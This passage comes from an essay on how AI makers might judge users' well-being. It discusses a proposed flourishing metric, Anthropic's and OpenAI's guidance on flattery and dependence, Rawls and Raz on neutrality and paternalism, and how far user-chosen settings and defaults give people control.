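where flourishing is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Because a weighted sum lets a gain in one dimension hide a loss in another, they add safeguards. A company should expand its use of an AI system only if every important dimension stays above an agreed floor, no group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds up under other reasonable weights, and no feasible alternative would do better. In their invented example, a company uses AI to change 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers feel less secure and find less meaning in what they do, so the company has to redesign the jobs before going further.

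This proposal combines an objective list with a concern for nature that goes beyond anyone's well-being. It would measure people's lives through surveys and records, but Ruan and colleagues have not yet tested it and say it is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward. The floors would protect the student's friendships if friendship were on the list, but they can't protect a good that nobody thought to include. The records also need careful reading. Divorce rates, for example, are suggested as one sign of how relationships are going, but divorces can become rarer because marriages have improved or because unhappy wives can't afford to leave. Ruan and colleagues want such records partly because surveys are too slow for companies that are adopting AI quickly, and Nguyen thinks this kind of institutional need makes numbers cruder.

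### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about users' well-being

The leading companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should not flatter people, and it should encourage only reliance that they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Claude should give emotional support to people who come to it for that, but it should also care whether they have people to turn to.

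Anthropic's guidance to Claude on dependence mostly follows an informed-desire theory, since the kinds of dependence that are acceptable are those the user would endorse on reflection. But Anthropic also tells Claude to draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life, which sounds more like an objective-list theory.

OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on helping people pursue their own goals. It also warns against flattery, and since October 2025 has told models to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Laukkonen and colleagues report that an update in December 2025 included the instructions "love humanity, be curious, be warm". These instructions describe a character but don't specify what is good for the user. Like Anthropic, OpenAI seems to respect people's desires while also believing that human company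 is good for them.

Both documents set out how a model should act, so a company can follow its own document perfectly and still not know whether its users are better off. Grading conversations tests only the model's answers. Trials such as the four-week study of ChatGPT users, which asked people about their loneliness and social lives, come closer to measuring what the companies say they care about.

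### Who should choose the standard

John Rawls thought free people will always disagree about the good life, even when they reason well. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that a state should therefore not base its fundamental laws on one religion or philosophy of life. It can still provide what he called *primary goods*, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income, because people need them whatever their goals. On this view, a government could fairly require AI systems to be honest about their sources, but not to lead people towards prayer or away from video games.

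Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and a company is not a state. People can stop using Claude more easily than they can leave their country. But if a few systems advise hundreds of millions of people, their makers may influence how people live more than many laws do. It is then reasonable to ask them for some of the same restraint.

An adviser cannot be completely neutral. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to accept a promotion that would take her far from her elderly mother. Listing salary first and her mother last suggests that salary matters more, and reversing the order suggests the opposite. Rawls accepted that no state can be neutral in its effects and asked only that it not set out to favour one view of the good. An AI system could meet a similar standard by asking the woman what she cares about before advising her.

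Joseph Raz thought that liberals should give up neutrality. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that living autonomously is itself part of a good life, at least in modern societies, and that people need a range of worthwhile options to do so. Choosing freely among worthless options has little value. A government may therefore support good options, for example by paying for museums, and discourage bad ones, but it should rarely use force, because force takes away the autonomy the government is trying to promote. If a lonely man asked only for a playlist, a system designed on Raz's principles might give him the playlist and also mention the local choir.

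Raz's critics reply that even gentle encouragement treats adults as poor judges of their own lives. The philosopher Jonathan Quong makes this objection to state support for worthwhile pursuits. The objection seems too strong when applied to a friend who suggests joining a choir, but a friend does not make the same suggestion to 100 million people or profit from their answers. An adviser's power may matter more than whether it has a view of the good.

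Some states do impose a view. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how Chinese law requires generative AI to conform to the core socialist values set by the Communist Party. They would prefer many centres of authority, with different communities adapting AI systems to their own values. This resembles Nguyen's federalism.

The companies have also consulted the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about a thousand people draft principles for a model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did as well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of the Model Spec that respondents disagreed with, though it turned down some proposals, including one on generating erotica. Consultation makes the documents more legitimate, but it too risks value swamping, because a principle that a thousand strangers can accept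 is likely to leave out what any one of them cares about most.

### Whether letting users choose avoids paternalism

Laukkonen and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism mainly by arguing that users should decide what a system helps them to become, and should be free to choose one that simply follows instructions.

Tom watches videos in bed and tells his AI assistant to block them after eleven. At half past eleven he tells it to unblock them. If the assistant obeys, it satisfies only his latest preference, but if it refuses, it overrules him by following his own earlier instruction. Calling the refusal paternalistic would be misleading, because nobody else has decided that sleep is better for him than videos. He could also require a day's notice before the rule changes, which would let him revise it after some thought but not on impulse.

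So user choice avoids the plainest kind of paternalism, but it does this by relying on preferences again, this time Tom's preferences about his own desires. That is a real improvement on counting clicks, but it leaves open whether those preferences are good ones. The man who was taught that leisure is sinful, for example, could ask an assistant to fill his every hour with work. User choice is therefore more convincing as an answer to who may decide for people than as an account of what is good for them.

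Letting users adjust an AI assistant's settings gives them only partial control, because most people never change them. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension scheme automatically. Membership rose from about half to 86 per cent, although everyone was as free to join or leave as before. Whoever sets an assistant's defaults will therefore choose for most of its users. A company could make people choose when they first open the app, but it would still have to write the options and decide their order.

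Individual settings also can't help the students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok together. A community could make that choice for them, but communities can be paternalistic too. Suppose a strict religious school gives its pupils an AI tutor that won't discuss other faiths. The parents chose the school and the school chose the tutor, but a fifteen-year-old who has begun to doubt her religion had no say in either. The tutor might have been her only way to ask about other faiths in private.
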